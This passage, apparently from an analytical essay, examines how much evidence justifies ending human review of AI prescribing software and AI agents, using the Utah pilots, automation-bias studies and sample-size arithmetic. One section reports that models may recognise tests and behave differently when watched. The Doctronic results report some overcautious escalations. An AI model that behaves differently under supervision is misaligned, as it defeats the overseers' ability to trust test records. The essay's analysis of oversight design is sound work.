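Training and warnings don't solve it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ordinary advice from GPT-4o, and half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70 percent did, according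 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In a cell-classification experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people given wrong advice misclassified 35 percent of the affected images, compared with 32 percent when they were warned that the AI could err. People without AI misclassified 4 percent.

Some studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or 7 percent. In the trial behind *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6 percent of observations. These low rates are good for patients, but a promotion test needs the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch, and both figures are shares of all cases, including those where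 the AI was right. If software is wrong 1 percent of the time, even a reviewer who accepts every answer can lose accuracy in at most 1 percent of cases.

That share probably falls as the software improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who keeps checking until another minute would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. Under the model's assumptions, such a reviewer lets through a fixed rate of errors, *q*†, however often the software fails. If the software's failure rate is *q*, then:

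share of errors caught = 1 − *q*†/*q*

When *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the reviewer's time and nothing gets caught. In Lijo's example an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to put right if it escapes, which makes *q*† about 0.85 percent. The supervised record would then look like this:

| True failure rate | Errors caught | Recorded failure rate |
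|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 9.15% |
| 5% | 83% | 4.15% |
| 2% | 58% | 1.15% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.15% |
| 0.8% | none | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the software becomes ten times better but its record becomes about sixty times better. Few reviewers are this calculating, and Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, who checked drafts against company filings. When Lijo told them the error rate was a tenth of its true value, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. If people behave even roughly like this, a committee can't assume that the detection rate it measures in the first month will hold for the rest of the supervised period.

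Improving the display seems to help less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Reviewers who decide first

The committee has to use the decision a physician writes down before seeing the software's answer, because that answer can't have swayed it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer. Physicians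 kept their correct answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong one, compared with 23 of the 25 where none did.

The first answers would have exposed the AI's error in all 48 of these decisions, but the final answers would have exposed it in only 31. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found the same weakness in people reading X-rays. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students, even though they had answered before seeing the AI's feedback.

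It is less clear whether clinicians provide better care when they decide before seeing the AI's advice. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. The difference between those two uses was not significant. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies with conflicting results. In one, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own answer. In the other, veterinary radiologists did worse that way because they rarely changed their minds. That stubbornness is a drawback for patients but useful in a promotion test, because it keeps the radiologists' judgement independent of the software's.

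The software mustn't see the physician's answer either. If it did, it might repeat that answer, and the agreement rate would largely reflect copying.

Deciding first takes as much physician time as doing the work without software. The physician can also be wrong, as the 70.8 percent shows, so a panel still has to settle disagreements. A committee might have physicians decide first in a random fifth of cases and review the rest in the ordinary way. Comparing the failure rates in the two groups would show roughly how much ordinary review misses.

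Blinding can also mean hiding whether a decision came from software or a colleague, as METR did with code changes. This makes the comparison fairer but may make reviewers less alert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed a first reading of each mammogram by either an AI or another radiologist. They corrected the first reader in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew the source and in 13.6 percent when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from an AI rather than a radiologist. A hospital could therefore hide the source when it measures how often physicians reject each other's renewals, and disclose it when the review is meant to protect patients.

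### Planted errors

A committee can measure detection by putting known errors in the queue, which Weber and Taneja recommend doing periodically for AI agents. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, they are catching about 60 percent. Dividing the recorded failure rate by that share gives an estimate of the true one:

3% / 0.6 = 5%

Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 43 to 75 percent, which puts the corrected failure rate between 4.0 and 6.9 percent, before allowing for sampling error in the observed 3 percent. The correction also applies to clean records. With 60 percent detection, 250 cases without a recorded failure give an upper confidence bound of about 2 percent instead of 1.2, and ruling out a 5 percent failure rate takes 99 clean cases instead of 59.

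The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Some kinds of error are much easier to catch than others, so planting only obvious ones would make reviewers look far better than they are. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists dismissed 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, 46 percent of those about tiny deposits and only 21 percent of those about harmless masses. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed one kind of defect 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent of the time.

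The software's own mistakes are a good source of errors to plant. Kim and colleagues wanted pharmacists to see many errors from a pill-recognition model that was right 98.5 percent of the time, so they chose enough images the model had really misread to lower its accuracy in the experiment to about 79 percent. In 93 percent of these mistakes, the model had confused two pills of the same colour and shape, which someone inventing errors might not have thought of. A hospital could collect such mistakes in shadow mode and plant them later.

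The committee also has to decide how often to plant errors. If the software fails 1 percent of the time, planting 40 errors among 1,000 renewals would make errors five times as common, and reviewers who keep finding errors look harder. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but it is still a reason to spread planted errors thinly over the whole supervised period. The ordering system must block planted errors from taking effect even if the reviewer approves them, and the committee must leave them out of the software's record.

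Two reviewers can also estimate how many errors they missed, without planting errors, if they check the same cases separately. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, the second reviewer caught two-thirds of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also caught two-thirds of all the errors, there were about 15. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they missed about one. This estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to see, which seems likely.

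### Cases that fail together

All the case numbers so far assume independence, and supervised cases often come in groups. They may share a patient, a clinic or a day. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between results within a group, the record carries about as much information as this many independent cases:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If 250 cases come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they are equivalent to 250/1.8, or about 139, independent cases. The upper bound on the error rate after a clean record then rises from 1.2 to 2.1 percent. If reviewers also catch only 60 percent of errors, it rises to about 3.5 percent, almost three times the committee's original figure.

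Larger groups reduce the effective number of cases further. If the same 250 cases come from five clinics with 50 each, they count as only 23, and the bound is about 12 percent. Collecting more cases at those clinics would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 25, the number of groups divided by the correlation. In the earlier example of a drug database that is out of date on some days, all renewals on a given day succeed or fail together. The correlation is 1, so 145 cases from one day count as one.

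Medical datasets often include several records from the same patient. Kwong and colleagues' first silent trial included 523 kidney records from 150 patients, an average of 3.5 each. If the correlation between records from the same patient were 0.5, the 523 records would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones. The number would be even lower because some patients had many more scans than others.

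A clean record can't be used to estimate *r*, because it has no failures to show whether they cluster. The committee can instead use a value from shadow mode or from an earlier version. It can also avoid needing *r* by taking one case per patient and spreading the cases over many clinics and weeks. A stricter alternative is to count whole groups. Fifty groups of five without a failure give an upper bound of 5.8 percent on the share of groups that contain a failure. This bound is less informative about single cases, but it doesn't depend on a guess about *r*.

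### Kinds of case that never came up

A type of case that makes up 1 percent of the software's work has an 8 percent chance of not appearing in 250 cases (0.99²⁵⁰). If there are 20 such types, the chance that at least one is missing is about 80 percent. Those that do appear will typically appear two or three times, which is far too few to judge how well the software handles them.

Waiting for enough rare cases is slow. To exclude a 5 percent failure rate for one of these types, the committee needs 59 cases of it without a failure, which would arrive among about 5,900 ordinary ones. The hospital can oversample more quickly by sending every case of the rare type to the supervised queue or drawing old ones from its files. Angelidis and colleagues put this second option early in their plan for disaster-mapping agents. Before any live use, they would replay archived emergencies and compare the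 agent's maps with those that analysts delivered at the time.

Oversampling distorts the overall failure rate, so the committee has to weight each type by its real share. Suppose the software fails in two of 200 routine cases and three of 60 rare ones. The raw rate is 5/260, or 1.9 percent. If the rare type is 1 percent of real work, the weighted rate is:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% = 1.04%

The committee needs both the weighted rate, which describes the service as a whole, and the 5 percent, which is a reason to keep reviewing the rare type.

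Sossavi and colleagues used the same kind of weighting. The 220 women in their study had 95 cancers, a far higher rate than in a screening programme, so they recalculated the results for a prevalence of 0.6 percent. At that prevalence, only 2.7 percent of positive results with the AI as first reader would have been cancers. Weighting corrects the mix of cases, but it does not correct for any extra care reviewers take when they keep seeing difficult ones.

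Reviewers can't oversample a type of case that nobody has thought of. They can help by noting anything unusual about a case, even when the software handled it correctly. If new kinds of case are still turning up at the end of the supervised period, that period has probably been too short.

### Software that recognises a test

Some general-purpose models may behave differently when their input suggests that someone is testing or watching them. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment commissioned by governments, noted in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The supervised record of such a model may show only how it behaves under supervision. This is much less worrying for a program that only classifies images of the eye than for an agent that reads messages and instructions.

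The main precaution is to give the software the same inputs whether or not anyone will review the case, and to choose the reviewed cases at random afterwards. The committee can then compare failure rates between the formal test and ordinary work. A clear difference would be a reason to stop. But finding no clear difference in a few hundred cases would rule out only a large one, and no number of ordinary cases can show how the model would behave in a situation that hasn't yet come up.

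### A separate trial

A company can also test its software in a dedicated trial instead of relying on busy reviewers' notes. The best-known example is the trial of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff photographed their eyes, and the software assessed the images. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without knowing the software's results. The software detected 87 percent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. The minimums, fixed in advance, were 85 and 82.5 percent.

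The trial recorded the software's results without review, so no reviewer could hide its errors by correcting or overlooking them. The people who set the reference standard could not see the software's answers and had better images than it did. For prescription renewals, a comparable trial would freeze one version of the software and give an outside panel each patient's full record. It would also follow patients long enough to find missed side effects and hospital admissions.

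Later testing has varied by product. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial, tests in several countries and post-market evidence for the same product, now called LumineticsCore. The best published evidence for several competing products was a retrospective study or a silent trial. The review found no peer-reviewed clinical evidence for another competitor, DeepDee.

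### What remains unknown at promotion

Even if a committee used all these methods, some important questions would still be open when it promoted the software. The panel, the reviewers and the software may all make the same mistake, for example if they rely on the same outdated guideline. Blinding doesn't help with that, and only patients' outcomes might reveal it. Failures that happen once in 100,000 cases almost certainly won't appear in these tests. A later update can also make the whole record out of date.

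People will change their behaviour too. During the supervised period, a physician reads each form and may phone a patient who has described new chest pain in the wrong box, where the software had no reason to consider it. If the committee records only whether the renewal was right, the comparison leaves out the value of that call. After promotion, patients may learn which answers get a renewal without delay, and pharmacists who knew that a physician had checked each prescription may go on assuming it. Shadow mode can't reproduce any of this, because nobody in the clinic or the pharmacy is relying on the software yet. Random assignment comes closest, but only if the unreviewed group is large enough and lasts long enough for people to start treating the software as they will once physicians stop reviewing its decisions.

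## Promotion rules now used for AI prescribers and software agents

Utah has approved AI pilots from five health companies, and its documents show how one regulator decides when physicians can stop checking every case. Doctronic, the first, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Legion Health renews only psychiatric drugs, and August AI will renew routine prescriptions. Nolla Health's software starts treatment for acne, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported on 8 October that the August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not yet begun.

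### Doctronic's changing rule

Doctronic's original agreement moves from reviewing renewals before they are issued to reviewing them afterwards at 250 patients, and to monthly sampling at 1,250. The company measures approval, transmission and agreement rates from the start. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. The stated aim is "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, but no measure in any phase has a pass mark.

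Some accounts, such as the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, said that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers would sample about 10 percent. The signed agreement instead counts patients, with no separate count for each class. But the state has since moved towards separate counts. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, though the state must still approve the move to the second phase.

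The new rule is a clear improvement because 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets no longer count as evidence about antidepressants. If the groups match the roughly nine classes in the agreement's drug list, promoting all of them will take at least 2,250 supervised prescriptions.

Those classes are still broad. The list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, an anticoagulant that is much riskier, and the hay-fever drug cetirizine in the same class as prednisone, a steroid that is dangerous to stop suddenly after long use. Doctronic could therefore earn autonomy for prednisone mostly by renewing hay-fever tablets. The classes mainly follow what each drug treats, but a promotion test needs groups of drugs that can go wrong in similar ways.

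The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the signed agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second prescription and sometimes a third. If patients average 2.5 prescriptions each within a group, 250 prescriptions come from 100 people. If results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, those 250 prescriptions provide about as much information as 143 independent cases. The upper confidence bound after a clean record is then 2.1 percent instead of 1.2 percent.

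Doctronic's record doesn't have to be free of errors, though. In April 2026 the state told its medical board that the company had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that clinical pilots generally have to meet a numeric agreement rate, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance" rather than extending the timeline. This is stricter than the usual practice with surgeons, who often get another attempt after a bad proctored case. But without a published number for Doctronic, outsiders can't tell what record would keep it from advancing.

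One advantage of leaving the decision to officials is that they can consider how severe each disagreement is, which an agreement rate alone doesn't measure. They could still do this if they published a maximum number of disagreements, and a much lower maximum for dangerous mistakes, before the count begins.

### The first five months of data

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, including the agreement rates of 91 and 97 percent described earlier. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out as:

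| Software's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence bound. If the 91 percent came from 200 recommended renewals, for example, the upper bound on the rate of disagreement would be about 13 percent.

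TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when physicians disagreed with the AI, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the prescription. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to grade the disagreements, and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

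These grades are reassuring about the cases in which somebody objected, but they can't cover cases where the physician agreed with the software because both lacked important information. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney diagnosis, the software might recommend renewal, the physician might agree, and the record would show a success.

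Utah told its medical board in a set of slides, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides give no figures for either rate. The comparison also depends on which cases a second physician reviewed. If those were only disputed renewals, they can't show how often physicians would object to renewals that a colleague had approved.

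Evidence from before the pilot predicted these results poorly. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. A committee using that figure as its prior would have expected disagreement in fewer than one case in 100, but the first reviewers disagreed in nine in 100. Diagnosing a sore throat and renewing a heart drug are different tasks, so the study may have been accurate but of little use to the state in predicting how the software would handle renewals.

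Reducing overcaution could also raise the failure rate. Suppose Doctronic adjusts the software, which then approves all 87 of the overcautious escalations but also 19 of the 193 appropriate ones. It would renew 826 prescriptions in every 1,000 requests, and about 41 of those renewals would be wrong by the two-physician standard. The failure rate among renewals would rise from 3 to 5 percent. The state wrote in its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome" and that it wasn't in a hurry to see less of it. Any such adjustment should restart the count for the drugs it affects.

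### The dispute with the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April 2026, which 11 of its 14 members signed. The board objected to the process as well as the risk. It said it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals beforehand.

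The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and asked for many changes. They offered to share data on agreement rates and escalations, and invited the board to comment on future proposals. They also suggested that the board had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting.

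Neither the board's letter nor the state's includes a failure rate. The board argued that every refill needs a physician's reassessment, which would rule out promotion however well the AI performed. The state argued that the pilot was safe because physicians were still checking every refill, but that doesn't establish when physicians should stop checking.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. Utah has since published results and started an independent evaluation, which addresses much of that criticism.

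The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that software is safe to use independently. It wanted evaluators to check whether the software misses clinically significant problems, wrongly refuses refills or serves some groups of patients worse than others. These are reasonable things to measure, and agreement rates don't cover most of them. The college also urged the board to oppose autonomous renewal until there was "clear, independently validated evidence". But "clear" evidence is no easier to apply as a standard than "consistent safety", because officials could disagree about whether a company had met it.

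Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in May to the staged design itself, because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true of every promotion, but the objection is strongest where occasional review is unlikely to find a problem before it causes harm, and much weaker for mistakes that a pharmacist or patient would notice at once.

The two sides have since begun to work together. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office and comments on proposals. In its slides, the state asked board members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The slides' long-term ideas include a licence for AI with a "digital residency", much like the supervised period that Bressman and colleagues proposed.

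Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its initial term was due to end in October 2026, and the state said continuing beyond that would need a new decision.

### What the software can't see

In response to criticism, the state considered requiring Doctronic to retrieve each patient's health record. Pharmacy data show which drugs a patient has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, explains that the software may be missing other information that a full record can show, such as falling kidney function, a new pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug that still looks active at the pharmacy.

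The memo's main argument against a strict requirement is that many human prescribers lack this information too. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Clinicians covering for a colleague often process refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. The memo also cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

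But as the memo concedes, an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, whereas the software relies on a text conversation. Past records also matter most in long-term treatment. The state still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and ask those who declined to share their records why.

This compromise is easier to defend while physicians review every renewal, because they can ask for a missing test result before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, they can ask only afterward. During the supervised period, the state could test how much the records matter by having a separate physician review the same renewals with the full record, for patients who agree to share it. The committee could then compare the two verdicts. Patients who share records may differ from those who don't,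 but the comparison would at least show how many apparent successes depended on missing information.

The memo is also inconsistent about laboratory monitoring. It says that a health record would add only modest protection because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it requires a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and up-to-date laboratory values for anticoagulants.

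The extra requirements are more convincing than that argument. The memo proposed the following rules for particular drugs:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding before each refill; 30 days' supply at first; physician visit at about day 90, then physician review twice a year |
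| Long-term prednisone | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. Under the original rule, flecainide would have advanced with the other drugs after 250 patients, even if no one had ever renewed it. For the remaining drugs, the memo in effect limits how much autonomy the software can earn, because a physician must see the patient at fixed intervals however good the software's record is.

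The memo also covered liability for mistakes. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Its current rules forbid broad liability disclaimers and require companies to carry insurance or self-insure. Liability affects promotion because a company that saves $5 on every review it skips, but pays at most $200 for a hospital admission, will want promotion far too early.

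### Pass marks for Legion and Nolla

Legion's agreement has the numbers that Doctronic's lacks. The software may renew drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and their agreement rate must exceed 98 percent. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the rate must exceed 99 percent. After that, they check a random sample each month.

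An agreement rate above 98 percent over 250 cases allows at most four disagreements, and a rate above 99 percent over 1,000 cases allows at most nine. With four disagreements in 250 cases, the upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is about 3.6 percent.

Two sources describe Nolla's rule differently. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a physician approves each prescription, and a second stage of 500 patients, in which a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the software has issued them. In the third stage, physicians review a sample every week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a first stage in which two independent physicians approve each prescription, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10 percent. It also lets a pilot apply to leave the first stage only after at least 95 percent agreement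 and no missed "hard stops" (reasons to refuse or escalate, such as pregnancy or severe acne) across hundreds of cases. One hundred patients would not normally provide hundreds of cases, so the two descriptions may not refer to the same version of the plan.

If Nolla had to reach 95 percent on 100 cases, it could have five disagreements. The chance of passing each test depends on how often physicians would disagree with the software in the long run:

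| True rate of disagreement | Nolla, 100 cases | Legion, first 250 | Legion, next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 92% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 62% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

Legion's first test is fairly good at separating systems with a 1 percent error rate from those with a 3 percent error rate. It rejects a 1 percent system 11 percent of the time and passes a 3 percent system 13 percent of the time. The state hasn't published whether a company that fails may try again with another 250 requests. With one retry, the 3 percent system's chance of passing would rise to 24 percent.

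The second test would almost certainly catch that system, but only after its renewals had started reaching patients. Physicians would dispute about 30 of the 1,000 requests. The tenth disagreement makes failure certain and would come after about 333 requests on average, but a company that checks the total only at the end would find out too late. Pausing at the tenth disagreement would spare most of the later patients without changing the test's result.

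Legion's rule may be too strict for good software. A system that reviewers disagree with in 1 percent of cases would pass both stages only 41 percent of the time, and some of those disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes. If physicians object to 2 percent of sound renewals, even flawless software would have about a 0.2 percent chance of passing. In the comparison of physicians' scores described earlier, physicians agreed with each other on at most 95 percent of cases, so a physician might well fail Legion's test.

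Renewing an antidepressant for a stable patient may be so routine that physicians agree more than 99 percent of the time. If they agree less often, the company's easiest way to pass is to find lenient reviewers. A fairer rule would have an outside panel settle disagreements and check a random sample of the agreements, then count only confirmed failures toward the limit. Allowing four confirmed failures in 250 cases would keep the arithmetic the same, but the result would reflect the software's performance rather than the reviewers' habits.

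Nolla's test is much easier. Five disagreements in 100 cases give an upper bound of about 10 percent on the true disagreement rate. That may be tolerable because the drugs are creams and gels for mild or moderate acne, and a poor choice will usually cause some irritation and waste a few weeks. The software can choose only from approved treatments, and Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in earlier cases. A system with a 4 percent disagreement rate would pass the test about 79 percent of the time.

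The requirement of no missed hard stops covers the more serious risks, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If the first 100 patients include ten such cases and the software catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26 percent of such cases in the long run. Reviewers could test this faster, and without risk to anyone, by sending the software made-up patients who are pregnant, under 18 or allergic to a treatment.

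Software with Doctronic's 9 percent rate of first-reviewer disagreement would practically never pass Legion's first test. If only the 3 percent of renewals that neither physician endorsed counted as failures, it would pass 13 percent of the time. This doesn't show that Legion's software is better, because the drugs and patients differ. But the state had both rules in force at once, and Legion's rule would almost certainly have blocked Doctronic's promotion, while Doctronic's own rule left the decision to officials' judgement.

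### How people promote software agents

Software agents, which take actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, are usually promoted much less formally than in Utah. A coding agent commonly asks before it runs a command, and the user can approve it once, approve all similar commands from then on, or turn off the questions altogether. The second option promotes the agent for one kind of action, and the third promotes it for everything.

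Most users who stop checking an agent's commands have no fixed number of cases in mind. If someone stops after five good commands and no bad ones, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the agent's error rate is still 45 percent. The user also has other evidence, having seen the code and perhaps used similar tools. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing hidden defects, so feeling at ease with an agent is a poor substitute for a record of its performance.

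Users have an understandable reason to stop approving each request. An agent that asks 200 times a day, at ten seconds a time, takes up 33 minutes. If nearly every request is harmless, people start to approve without reading. They may be right to turn off the requests, but hundreds of unread approvals provide almost no evidence that doing so is safe.

Several proposals from 2026 would replace this habit with rules. Weber and Taneja's scheme, The Digital Apprentice, moves an agent up a level of autonomy when people need to correct its work less often. Besides allowing repeated attempts, the scheme can promote an agent that hasn't improved, because the correction rate also falls when people stop looking for mistakes. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 5 percent of its outputs and never improves. At first its reviewer corrects 80 percent of the mistakes, but three windows later the reviewer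 is tired and corrects only 40 percent. The correction rate falls from 4 percent of outputs to 2 percent. In a window of 50 outputs, that raises the agent's chance of meeting a 2 percent threshold from 40 percent to 74 percent.

A scheme that rewards falling correction rates should require the planted-error tests that Weber and Taneja recommend before it promotes an agent. If the reviewer catches fewer planted errors than before, a lower correction rate shouldn't count in the agent's favour. The scheme should also grade corrections by severity, since rewriting a stiff sentence in an email matters far less than removing the wrong recipient.

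Taneja and Weber's other design promotes an agent after 59 approvals in a row, counted separately for each combination of resource and type of action. An agent could then earn the right to delete files in a temporary folder without earning the right to delete from a customer database. The separation is sensible, but even a flawless agent would need 5,900 approvals to be promoted in 100 combinations, and a tired user will not read every request carefully.

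Angelidis and colleagues propose requiring different kinds of evidence at different stages for disaster-mapping agents, starting with archived emergencies before any live use. This approach suits coding agents well because a developer can replay old tasks on a copy of the project and compare the results with what people did. An outside tester could also run such tasks once and certify the agent for a given level of autonomy, so that each user would not have to build a separate record. The certificate would apply only to the version tested and the permissions it had in the test. An agent that can safely edit code in an isolated copy may be dangerous with the password to the live system.

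### Actions that can be undone

How much evidence an agent needs depends heavily on whether someone can undo its mistakes. Say an approval takes ten seconds and catches every mistake. Asking for approval then saves time only if the failure rate is above ten seconds divided by the time a mistake costs. The table uses invented costs:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Failure rate at which approval pays | Clean cases needed to exclude it |
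|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | 2 minutes | 8.3% | 35 |
| Sending colleagues the wrong meeting time | 20 minutes | 0.83% | 358 |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | 200 hours | 0.0014% | about 216,000 |

A user can reasonably stop approving file edits within a day and review the finished work instead. No user will ever see enough database actions to justify dropping approval for them, and the protection is worth the ten seconds each approval takes. People who approve everything in the same way give most of their attention to actions that hardly need it, and may have little left for the database.

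If someone can restore the database from a backup in 20 minutes, the required number of clean cases falls from about 216,000 to 358. An organisation that wants to give an agent more autonomy should therefore first ask whether it can make the agent's actions reversible, for example by delaying deletions for a week, holding emails for ten minutes or letting the agent work on a copy. This works only if somebody notices the mistake in time to undo it.

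An agent's actions can also affect people other than its user. A programmer who lets an agent edit a private project is the one harmed by a bad edit, so a casual promotion rule is mostly that programmer's own business. If the agent writes to customers or changes a shared database, its mistakes harm people who haven't agreed to the risk, and the user's convenience is a poor basis for promotion. Patients in Utah are in a similar position, which is a good reason for the state, rather than the company, to set the rule there.

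The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to test a use of AI if mistakes could do serious or lasting damage. Prescription errors are only partly reversible. A physician can cancel a bad renewal by phone, but can't reverse a stroke or serious bleed that has already happened. Limiting the first supply of an anticoagulant to 30 days, as the state's memo proposed, would shorten the time a patient could spend on the wrong drug before someone checks again, though it wouldn't make the software more accurate.

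## When the failures that matter are too rare to count

A user would need about 216,000 clean cases before it made sense to let an AI system make unapproved changes to a database with no backup, and no user will ever collect that many. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem with fatal crashes. They removed the safety driver anyway, and researchers have spent a decade arguing about what evidence could justify doing so.

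### The 275 million miles

Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no worse. They treated each mile as a case and each death as a failure, and applied the zero-failure formula:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

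A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death would make the test fail. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cover that distance without a death only 5 percent of the time, and a fleet five times as safe would do so only 55 percent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock therefore worked out what a test would take if some failures happened, and did the same for injuries and crashes:

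| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
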